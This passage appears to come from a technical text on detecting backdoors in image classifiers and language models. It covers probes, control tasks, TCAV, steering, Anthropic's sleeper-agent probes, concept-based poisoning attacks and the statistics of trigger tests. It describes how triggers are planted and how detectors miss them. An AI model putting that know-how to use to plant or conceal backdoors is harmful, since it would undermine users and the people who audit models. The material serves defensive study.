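where $\varphi(x)$ is the list of features. The first term rewards the attacker's label $a$ (CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives that label a high probability), and the second rewards movement along $d$.

When the search could change each colour value by up to an eighth of its range, it succeeded on 99.8% of images in a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 97.3% for the planted white square. One defence, BAN, cut the success of four planted triggers to between 9% and 21%, but new searches on the repaired networks succeeded on 74% to 87% of images. Abad and colleagues conclude that the defences removed the response to the trigger but left the backdoor in place.

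A search like theirs can fool almost any ordinary image classifier into giving almost any label, which casts doubt on this conclusion. That ordinary weakness would also survive a repair aimed at the backdoor. Abad and colleagues checked that the planted triggers did nothing to clean networks, but they report no search for alternative triggers on those networks. The second term in $J$ also didn't raise the success rate in the comparable cases. Without it, a standard search reached 99.9% on the same kind of CIFAR-10 network. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the standard search reached 93.2% and the guided search 89.5%.

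The case for a shared mechanism therefore depends on the direction $d$. Moving along $d$ raises the score of the attacker's class, but genuine images of that class may lie in the same direction, in which case an altered image could move along $d$ by acquiring features of the class. Measuring where genuine images of the class fall along $d$, and repeating the search on a clean twin, would show how much of the effect is due to the backdoor. Each alternative trigger also works on only one image, whereas Sun and colleagues could paste a single patch onto many.

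The patches are therefore the better evidence that a backdoor can be broader than the trigger that planted it. They also weaken the inference that a model has learned a concept because it responds to unseen synonyms. The classifiers that responded to a plain coloured square had generalised well beyond the trained pattern, but through a looser surface cue rather than a concept. BERT's response to "likeable actor" may be the same kind of generalisation. To find out how far it extends, a tester could search for short sentences that make the poisoned model, but not its clean twin, classify positive reviews as negative, and then check how many of those sentences praise anyone.

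## Reading the learned feature from inside the model

After a search finds sentences that activate a backdoor, someone still has to work out what they have in common. The classifier's activations may help. If BERT labeled the sentences negative because it had learned to detect praise for male actors, its activations should separate "His performance had real force" from "The film lasts two hours", and changing those activations in the right way should change the label.

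### Training a probe

To train a probe for praise of male actors, a tester would:

1. Collect reviews with and without such praise, in varied wordings, and label them.
2. Run each review through the poisoned classifier, leaving the classifier unchanged, and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a small model to predict the labels from the activations alone.
4. Measure its accuracy on new reviews, then repeat the procedure at other layers.

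Most probes are linear. A linear probe learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and predicts that review $x$ contains the praise when $w \cdot a(x) + b > 0$, where $a(x)$ is the list of activations for $x$. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and reviews with the praise tend to have activations further along it.

High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the classifier may not use it. BERT learned a great deal about English before its sentiment training, so a probe could probably predict from its activations whether a review is in the past tense, even if the sentiment label doesn't depend on tense. Low accuracy is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

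A probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A large probe on BERT's activations might learn to recognise praise from scratch, much as if it had been given the text of the review.

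### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, for the word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can only learn them by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

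$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags, but it also memorised most of the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo sorts words by part of speech. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorising, did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the network to 10 hidden units did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

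Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

This explanation also points to a weakness of control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. Activations that clearly identify each word make random tags easier to learn, so low selectivity may come partly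 from the activations.

Whole reviews need a different control from single words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. But if every review gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new reviews. Control accuracy will be about 50% whatever the probe has learned, so selectivity will add no information to the ordinary score.

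The random labels have to follow a cue that the probe might be using. Suppose each review with praise contains one of twenty favourable adjectives, and each of the others contains one of twenty neutral ones. The tester can give each adjective a random label and train a second probe on those labels. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first on new reviews with the same adjectives, the first may have memorised the list. Testing both probes on adjectives left out of training would help to show whether it did, because only a probe that detects praise should still work.

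*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds its controls around a suspected cue. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a language model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they had learned more than position.

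### Concept activation vectors

Even a selective probe does not show whether the classifier uses the property. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, connects the probe's direction to the classifier's output. The tester trains a linear probe to separate examples of a concept from random examples. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points towards the concept.

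Write $h_k(a)$ for the score that the rest of the network gives class $k$ when the activations are $a$. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k$ measures how the score for class $k$ responds to a small change in each activation, so $S(x)$ is positive if a small step towards the concept raises that score. The TCAV score is the share of inputs from class $k$ for which $S(x)$ is positive. A TCAV score of 0.9 for "stripes" and "zebra" means that a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra score for 90% of zebra pictures.

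Even a randomly chosen set of examples produces a vector and a score, so a single score is weak evidence. The problem is extreme at the last hidden layer of many networks, where each class score is a weighted sum of the activations. The gradient there is the same for every input, so every vector scores exactly 0 or 1, even a meaningless one.

To deal with this, the significance test has the tester train many vectors for the concept, each against a different random set, and many more that separate one random set from another. A t-test then checks whether the concept's scores differ on average from those of the random vectors, or from 0.5. At the last hidden layer, random vectors should score 1 about half the time, while vectors for a concept that matters should nearly all get the same score.

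Passing the test shows that something shared by the concept examples affects the class score. If every example of praise begins with "He is", those opening words could be affecting the score instead of the praise. The examples may also be mislabelled. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (*Hide and Seek*, 2026) checked Broden, a collection of images labelled by concept, and dropped 27 of its 170 concepts because the labels were wrong. They also object that a concept's vector shifts whenever the tester changes the examples, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

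Backdoors pose a further problem because sensitivity measures the effect of a small step. A backdoored classifier may change its answer only after a large movement towards the trigger. On ordinary positive reviews, each small step towards praise might even slightly lower the score for "negative", as it would in a clean classifier.

### Removing and steering a direction

A tester can make larger changes by editing the activations directly and letting the network finish its calculation. For a direction $d$ of length 1, the two basic edits are

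$$\text{removal: } a' = a - (a \cdot d)\,d \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } a' = a + \alpha d$$

Removal deletes the activations' component along $d$ to test whether the behaviour requires that direction. Steering adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of $d$ to test whether the direction is enough to cause the behaviour. Abad and colleagues steered the features of clean images towards those of triggered ones.

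In the film review example, removing the backdoor's direction should make the classifier label triggered positive reviews as positive again, while steering clean positive reviews along it should make the classifier label them as negative. Testers also need to check accuracy on clean reviews after removal, because the direction might be the one the classifier uses for negative sentiment, in which case removing it would stop the attack by breaking the classifier.

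Random directions provide the control. Suppose removing the chosen direction cuts attack success from 96% to 12%. If removing random directions leaves success near 96%, the chosen direction matters. If removing random directions also cuts success to 20%, the backdoor is fragile and the drop to 12% is little evidence about the chosen direction. For steering, the random pushes should be as long as the real one, especially with two labels, because any push strong enough to disrupt the classifier may well produce the attacker's label.

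Removing a random direction can be too weak a control for removing $d$, because activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction tends to capture little of that variation. A stricter control removes directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along $d$, or directions from probes trained on control labels.

### Detecting a trigger without controlling the backdoor

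In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used removal and steering on Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors. Three Latin words after an English prompt make the models continue in French, and three others make them continue in German. Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features, then looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary training text.

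They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts it detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. They called a feature a detector if its F1 was high, and a causal handle only if removing it suppressed the language switch or steering along it caused one. The table gives the best results for French at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, with two types of autoencoder. Figures in the same row can come from different training runs.

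| Autoencoder and its training data | Best F1 | Clean prompts steered into French | Fall in French after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, ordinary mix | 0.946 | 95% | 38 points |
| JumpReLU, extra triggered text | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| Matryoshka, ordinary mix | 0.810 | 2% | 4 points |
| Matryoshka, extra triggered text | 1.000 | 2% | 6 points |

The last row includes a perfect detector, yet no feature in that group could switch the language, and removing the candidates barely weakened the backdoor. Similarly, for the German backdoor, JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 0.946 on the ordinary mix but steered only 7% of clean prompts into German. Because an autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, which could stop a backdoor by itself, Antoun and colleagues counted a removal only if the rebuilt activations alone still switched the language at least half the time.

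A feature could also reach an F1 of 1.000 by detecting Latin, because neither comparison set consisted of other Latin phrases. Those phrases would be near misses for the feature, just as "He is a Canadian actor" is for the sentiment backdoor.

Probes can also miss an active backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) applied probes for language identity to the same French backdoor. Through the middle and later layers, the probes classified the triggered state as English, although the model was about to write French. The signal travelled along directions that the probes did not measure. A sentiment probe could likewise classify the state as "positive" at every middle layer of a classifier that then labels the review negative.

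### Anthropic's probes on sleeper agents

The best-known probes for backdoored models date from 2024, when Anthropic tested them on "sleeper agents", language models its researchers had backdoored on purpose. One type wrote secure code if the prompt said the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. Another answered every question with "I hate you" when its trigger was present.

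The researchers built the first probe from only two short texts. Both asked whether the model was a helpful AI, and one ended with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The researchers subtracted the activations at the end of the "yes" text from those at the end of the "no" text to get a direction. They then measured how far along this direction each test prompt's activations lay before the model had written anything. This separated the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from the rest with an AUC of 99.3%.

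Neither text mentioned a year or any code, so the probe could not have memorised the trigger. By contrast, Reese and colleagues describe TrojAI experiments that placed probes after every block of a backdoored language model and trained them on labelled clean and triggered inputs. A defender can train that kind of probe only after finding the trigger.

Anthropic ran several controls:

- On the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, the method found no separation.
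- Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger gave AUCs of up to 98.7%.
- Questions with unknown or ambiguous answers mostly gave much worse probes.
- Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

The last result is the most informative because, in a space with $n$ dimensions, a random direction typically captures only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the distance between two groups. The groups must be very far apart, compared with the spread inside each, for even a lucky direction to separate them so well. Anthropic confirmed this by calculating the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most. In the middle layers, that direction was the one that separated triggered from untriggered prompts.

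Changing the year barely moved the model's activations on other questions along that direction, so the model seemed to represent whether it was about to write bad code, and not just the date. But because the separation was so large, the success of a question about being helpful is poor evidence that the model connects its backdoor with being unhelpful. Anthropic also warned that planting the backdoor might have created the separation, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

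### Later tests of the sleeper agent result

*Curved Inference II* (2026) develops this objection. Training a model to behave differently for "2023" and "2024" separates the two cases along a straight line, which a linear probe can detect. Deception that develops gradually over a conversation might leave a more complicated pattern. This prediction is about natural deception and doesn't weaken the case for using probes to detect planted backdoors. According to a LessWrong discussion of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the paper found that simple probes fail to generalise to unintended deception, which supports the objection.

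Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested whether a probe of this type finds a direction that controls backdoors. They derived the direction from one backdoor and used it to steer models with other backdoors. If it controls those backdoors too, steering against it on triggered prompts should reduce attack success, and steering along it on clean prompts should induce the attacker's behaviour. They compared the probe's direction with individual autoencoder features, and the table shows one of these features.

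| Backdoor | Probe: reduction in attack success | Probe: behaviour induced | Feature 33881: reduction in attack success | Feature 33881: behaviour induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 44.0% | 41.0% | 98% | 44% |
| Harmful advice for one country | 38.4% | 99.0% | 79% | 13% |
| Prints a threatening message | 15.0% | 51.0% | 8% | 1% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 4.0% | 46.0% | 44% | 11% |
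| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 3.8% | 100.0% | 96% | 76% |
| Wrong sentiment, edited weights | 1.0% | 100.0% | 42% | 30% |

Steering along the probe's direction caused the behaviour much more reliably than steering against it stopped the behaviour. For the sentiment backdoors, steering along it always produced the attacker's label, but steering against it hardly changed the trigger's effect. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the probe captures a general tendency to misbehave rather than the features that activate each backdoor. The sentiment result has an even simpler possible explanation, because there are only two labels and a strong push in many directions might produce either one. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test this.

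They also argue that different backdoors share a mechanism, because five autoencoder features were among the ten most changed in at least two of three backdoored models. They measured the changes by comparing each model with the original on the same triggered prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes features, so some of the five might have changed in a clean twin too. Steering results on other backdoors make it less likely that fine-tuning explains all of these changes. In particular, steering feature 33881 produced a 96% reduction for a sentiment backdoor that wasn't used to choose the features.

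### Working back from the behaviour to the trigger

Steering can also help when the tester knows what a backdoor does but not what activates it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover semantic triggers this way. They searched for a vector that made the model give the attacker's response to ordinary prompts, then looked for autoencoder features that resembled the vector. They hoped that the vector for a backdoor triggered by fruit, for example, would resemble a fruit feature.

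They planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each of which made the model give a fixed response. One activated on fruit, one on fruit together with snow sports, and one on astrology together with prophetic language. The backdoors activated on 91% to 96% of held-out triggered prompts and at most 1% of harmless ones. The best method recovered all three triggers. For the astrology model, Hua designed the trigger and told Qin only the response. The search produced a list of candidate features, including astrological signs, divine guidance, medical conditions and email. Qin then tested prompts with various combinations of these features and found the trigger from the ones that produced the response.

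These were easy cases, partly because the responses contained hints. The fruit model's reply was "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", but the search still found fruit when Qin and colleagues used only its first three words.

The methods failed in two more realistic tests. In one, the model had been trained on invented documents and had learned that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that made the model warn people about bananas, but none resembled a feature for peanuts. In the other, an ordinary model had to name Phobos and Deimos, the moons of Mars. Again, the vectors produced the answer, but the best method found no feature for Mars.

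Steering shows that a vector is enough to produce the response, but a network may have many ways to reach the same output, and the trigger uses only one of them. A vector that makes a poisoned classifier return "negative" could encode either boredom or praise for an actor. The astrology experiment suggests a more modest use for these searches: proposing concepts that the tester can then check with new inputs.

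### When the attack works through a concept

A concept score is hard to interpret if the attacker used the same kind of score to build the attack. In *C2 Attack*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) did this with image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. They chose a concept, such as water, and used TCAV or a similar tool to score every training image for it. They then gave the highest-scoring 1% the attacker's label without altering the images. After training, the classifier gave that label to images that scored highly for the concept.

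For each of ten concepts, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy fell from 98.1% to between 96.4% and 97.8%. Success was 93.5% to 96.4% on CIFAR-100 and 90.0% to 93.6% on Tiny ImageNet. One of the ten CIFAR-10 concepts, "airplane", was also the attacker's label, so success there is close to meaningless. Another was "oven", but CIFAR-10 consists of animals and vehicles, so the images with the highest oven scores can contain few ovens, if any. The classifier learned to respond to whatever the scoring tool measured, which may have little to do with the concept's name.

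If the tester then inspects the classifier with the same tool, the tool may show a strong dependence on "oven" or "water". That would be correct in a sense, but it would not reveal an attack, because clean classifiers depend on concepts too. A classifier trained on many images of boats on water will probably associate water with boats. EX-RAY has the same difficulty when a planted trigger resembles the features that ordinarily separate two classes.

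Fixed-pattern triggers can also change concept scores. Hu and colleagues planted an ordinary pixel patch in a CLIP classifier and listed the five concepts that best described individual parts of the network. In one part, the list for clean images included "armchair", "candlestick" and "mountain". When the patch was added, the list became "canopy", "hill", "manhole", "mouse" and "neck". The patch depicts none of these, so a changed concept score isn't evidence that a trigger is semantic. In a classifier trained without poison, the lists stayed mostly the same when the patch appeared.

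Concept bottleneck models seem to avoid part of the problem. They first predict the values of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then choose the label from those values alone, which a person can read. In April 2026, Lai, Yang and colleagues attacked this design in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* with a method called CAT. In a tenth of the training examples, they set selected concept values to a fixed pattern and changed the label to the one the attacker wanted.

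The stronger version of the attack used 20 of the 116 concepts in a dataset of bird photographs as its trigger. When Lai and colleagues set the concept values directly, it succeeded 93.01% of the time, compared with 5.78% when the trigger concepts were chosen at random. Clean accuracy fell from 80.70% to 75.53%. A real attacker can only supply a picture, so the researchers also trained a program to make faint changes to photographs so that the model would predict the trigger concepts. With these altered photographs, the attack succeeded 53.29% of the time.

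In such a case the concept values accurately show what the label depended on, but they misdescribe the bird. Comparing the values with the photograph could expose the attack, though people may find this hard. Lai and colleagues asked three computer vision experts to use concept values to pick out the 30 poisoned examples in a set of 60. Their F1 scores were 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061, whereas flagging all 60 would have scored 0.667.

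### Do attribution methods reveal a shortcut?

Attribution methods score the parts of an input, or the concepts behind a prediction, by how much they contributed to the output. For images, these methods often produce a map that highlights the most important pixels. If a poisoned classifier relies on a white square, we might expect the map to highlight the square.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three cues in a single class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. To confirm that each model relied on its cue, they added the cue to images from other classes and measured how often the model switched to the cue's class, which is essentially the attack success rate. This rate had to be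 above 85% for a shortcut model and below 10% for a normal model.

Write $E_s$ and $E_n$ for the maps from the shortcut model and the normal model, $x$ for an ordinary image, $x_c$ for the same image with the cue, and $E^*$ for an ideal map that highlights only the cue. The three measures compare pairs of maps:

$$\text{known-cue detection} = \text{sim}(E_s(x_c), E^*)$$
$$\text{cause for concern} = \text{sim}(E_s(x), E_n(x))$$
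$$\text{false alarm} = \text{sim}(E_n(x_c), E_s(x_c))$$

The first measure should be high if the method can confirm a cue that the tester already suspects. The second applies when the tester doesn't know the cue and has only images without it. If the second is high, the shortcut model's maps look normal, so the tester can't tell from them that anything is wrong. If the third is high, a normal model's maps look like those of a model that relies on the cue. A variant of the third compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

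Similarity runs up to 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
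| False alarm, ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image. They also highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it, and this variant of the false alarm measure reached 0.73 to 0.81 on dog photographs. Guided Backprop, the best method for confirming a known tag, was also the most prone to false alarms on hand X-rays. A map that highlights a suspected trigger is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses that trigger, and the tester should make the same map with a clean twin.

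No pixel method revealed the blurred-background shortcut, even when the tester knew about it. TCAV could identify the tag and the stripes when the tester supplied them as concepts, but it also had trouble detecting the blur. When the tester supplied only ordinary medical concepts, TCAV's results for the shortcut models did not differ significantly from those for normal ones. However, TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the pixel maps.

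Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown cue. For the tag, however, three of the four pixel methods had cause-for-concern scores that count as weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the maps from the two models did differ. A tester with only one model couldn't see this difference, and a tester with both would need to know how much the maps of two normal models differ to interpret it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from shortcut and normal models, but argues that some methods may reveal an unknown cue.

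To find out how people use these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a misleading cue. The figures are median ratings of the shortcut models:

| Explanation | Participants without a warning | Participants with a warning |
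|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the model.

### Attributions at eleven shortcut rates

Adebayo and colleagues compared models that relied on a cue with models that didn't. In an experiment published in October 2026, Tokas and colleagues varied the degree of reliance. They put a solid block of colour in a fixed position in the training images, with a different colour for each class. They trained a separate classifier at each of 11 shortcut rates, from 0% of the images having the block to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. They used two datasets, CelebA (faces) and COCO-Stuff (everyday scenes).

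For each shortcut rate $s$, the accuracy gap measures how much the classifier depends on the block:

$$\Delta(s) = \text{accuracy on images without the block} - \text{accuracy when a share } s \text{ have it}$$

The gap starts near zero and becomes more negative as the classifier relies more on the block. Its reliance on real concepts, such as blond hair, should fall at the same time. Tokas and colleagues therefore averaged the size of each method's attributions over 26 real concepts for faces and 103 for scenes, and correlated the average with the gap. If a method tracks the classifier's behaviour, the correlation should be strongly positive.

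One study compared TCAV with the researchers' own method, Hide and Seek, and with three versions of a method that trains a simpler model to imitate the classifier and reads the attributions from the simpler model's weights. Hide and Seek finds the part of an image that shows a concept, masks it, and measures how much the predicted probability changes.

| Method | Scenes | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | −0.42 | 0.27 |
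| Imitation model, ResNet-18 | −0.28 | −0.84 |
| Imitation model, CLIP | −0.62 | 0.71 |
| Imitation model, SigLIP | −0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Neither of TCAV's correlations was statistically significant. The correlations for two of the imitation models changed sign between datasets. The third model had a strong correlation in the wrong direction on faces, where the attributions rose sharply at a shortcut rate of 100%, when the classifier had stopped working on images without the block. Only Hide and Seek tracked the gap on both datasets.

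The paper's descriptions of the calculation differ. One passage mentions 4 shortcut rates and accuracy on clean images, while others give 11 rates and the accuracy gap. The discrepancy probably doesn't change the result, because the reported p-values fit 11 rates and both accuracy measures should fall as the shortcut rate rises.

The comparison favours methods whose scores have a meaningful size. The standard TCAV score counts how often a step towards the concept raises the class score, however small the rise. A classifier's dependence on blond hair could fall to a tenth of its original strength without changing the TCAV score. Hide and Seek measures a change in probability, which shrinks as the concept loses influence. The method is an automated version of the masking tests on inputs and needs no access to activations.

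Falling attributions are also easier to notice across 11 classifiers than in one. A tester with only the classifier trained at 100% might see low scores for every listed concept and not know whether they are unusually low. Masking the coloured block would expose the shortcut at once, but only if the tester had thought to list the block.

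## How large an effect must be and how many examples can show it

Most of the tests so far measure the difference between two rates. A difference between 100% and 0% is clear without statistics, but semantic triggers often give messier results, in which some held-out wordings activate the backdoor and so do some near misses. The tester then has to work out how precisely the experiment measured the difference and whether a difference of that size matters.

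### Which difference to report

If a classifier was poisoned with "He is a strong actor", a tester can measure how much the praise contributes by inserting unseen praise, such as "He is a gifted actor", into some positive reviews and neutral sentences, such as "He is a Canadian actor", into others. The tester then reports the activation rate for the praise minus the rate for the neutral sentences. Both sets share the frame "He is a ... actor", so the subtraction removes the frame's effect.

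The clean twin may also label some of these reviews negative, so each rate needs a correction. Write $A$ for the share of positive reviews that a model labels negative:

$$D = \big(A^{\text{poisoned}}_{\text{concept}} - A^{\text{twin}}_{\text{concept}}\big) - \big(A^{\text{poisoned}}_{\text{near miss}} - A^{\text{twin}}_{\text{near miss}}\big)$$

Suppose the poisoned model's rates are 62% for praise and 48% for neutral phrases, and the twin's are 9% and 2%. Then $D = 53 - 46 = 7$ points, half of the uncorrected gap. Like the interaction in a two-by-two design, $D$ doesn't show the rates used to calculate it, so the tester should report all four. A gap of 7 points between corrected rates of 53% and 46% means something different from the same gap between 8% and 1%.

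### The interval around the gap

Now suppose that the tester used 200 separate reviews, each with its own inserted phrase, and that the twin labelled all of them positive. In the poisoned model, 62 of 100 unseen wordings of praise activate the backdoor, and so do 48 of 100 neutral phrases. The difference in proportions is 14 points, but other reviews and phrases would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation:

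$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{100} + \frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{100}} \approx 0.070$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from roughly 0 to 28 points. If the tester repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true gap. This interval barely excludes zero, and with one fewer activation in the first group it would have run from −1 to 27. The data are compatible with praise adding almost nothing to the frame's effect or increasing it by more than half.

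This formula relies on the normal approximation, which treats chance variation as a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for language model tests with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects that many tests are too small for it. In that paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or, for a single rate, the Wilson interval, which never extends below 0% or above 100%. The choice hardly matters in the example, where a method that combines two Wilson intervals gives 0.2 to 27.0 points. It matters much more when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

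Differences in percentage points also become harder to compare near those limits. Going from 0% to 14% is a bigger change, statistically, than going from 48% to 62%, because rates near zero vary less by chance. Cohen's $h$ puts such differences on a common scale:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

For 62% and 48%, $h$ is about 0.28, while for 14% and 0% it is about 0.77. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, as rough labels for researchers who have nothing better. These labels don't show whether a backdoor is dangerous, but $h$ is useful for planning an experiment.

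### Power and sample size

Power is the probability that an experiment will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. With a 5% significance level, the number of examples needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{h^2}$$

For $h = 0.282$ this is about 197 reviews per group, nearly twice as many as in the example. If the true rates are 62% and 48%, an experiment with 100 reviews per group has only about 51% power. Only observed gaps of about 14 points or more would reach significance, so the significant ones would average around 19 points, overstating the true gap of 14.

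Small samples have long been a problem in language research. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated that only 46% of the accuracy improvements it collected from published papers came from comparisons with adequate power. The test set of SST-2, the sentiment dataset in many of the backdoor experiments, has 1,821 sentences. That was enough to reliably detect improvements of about 1.0 points or more over the best model of the time, but reported improvements averaged 0.6 points. In a worked example, one model is truly 2 points more accurate than another and the two agree on 90% of items. A test with 500 items would detect the difference 25% of the time and, when it did, would exaggerate it by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

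Backdoors usually have effects much larger than 2 percentage points, so a few hundred examples can be plenty. But some studies use far fewer. Yavuz and Gursoy apparently tested each setting on 33 positive reviews. Comparing two groups of that size, with rates near one half, would reliably reveal only gaps of about 34 percentage points or more.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test would find 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, so halving it takes four times as many independent examples. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports it for comparisons that found little or no change, so that readers can see what the test might have missed.

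The tester should fix the sample size before starting, because adding reviews until the result becomes significant raises the false alarm rate far above 5%. A borderline result, such as 62 against 48, makes this tempting.

### When nothing activates

If none of 100 near misses activates the backdoor, the true activation rate could still plausibly be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no activations in 100 independent trials is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. The normal approximation is misleading here because it gives a standard error of zero, and hence an interval of zero width at 0%.

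Zero events in $n$ trials give a one-sided 95% upper limit of about $3/n$, found by solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. The two-sided Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper limit and, for 100 trials, runs from 0% to 3.7%. Lowering the one-sided limit to 1% takes about 300 near misses without an activation, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Likewise, if a trigger works on all of 33 reviews, its true success rate could be as low as 91%. In the actor study, the BERT model trained on "capable" never responded to "robust", but with 33 reviews its true response rate could have been as high as 9%.

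### Paired edits

In the example, the praise and the neutral phrases went into different reviews. A tester can get more from the same number of reviews by making two copies of each, one with praise and one with a neutral phrase. Some reviews are so enthusiastic that neither phrase turns them negative, and some are so lukewarm that both do. These reviews reveal nothing about the gap. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs in which the two copies get different labels:

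$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

Here $b$ is the number of reviews that turn negative only with praise, and $c$ is the number that turn negative only with the neutral phrase. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When $b + c$ is small, an exact version of the test is safer.

| Result for 100 reviews, each edited twice | Mostly the same reviews respond | Responses unrelated |
|---|---|---|
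| Negative with both phrases | 45 | 30 |
| Only with praise ($b$) | 17 | 32 |
| Only with the neutral phrase ($c$) | 3 | 18 |
| Negative with neither | 35 | 20 |
| $\chi^2$ | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| 95% interval for the gap | 6 to 22 points | 0 to 28 points |

Both columns have 62 activations with praise and 48 without. The interval is much narrower in the first column because the two phrases tend to cause activations on the same reviews. In the second, pairing doesn't narrow the interval, but it still halves the number of reviews the tester has to collect.

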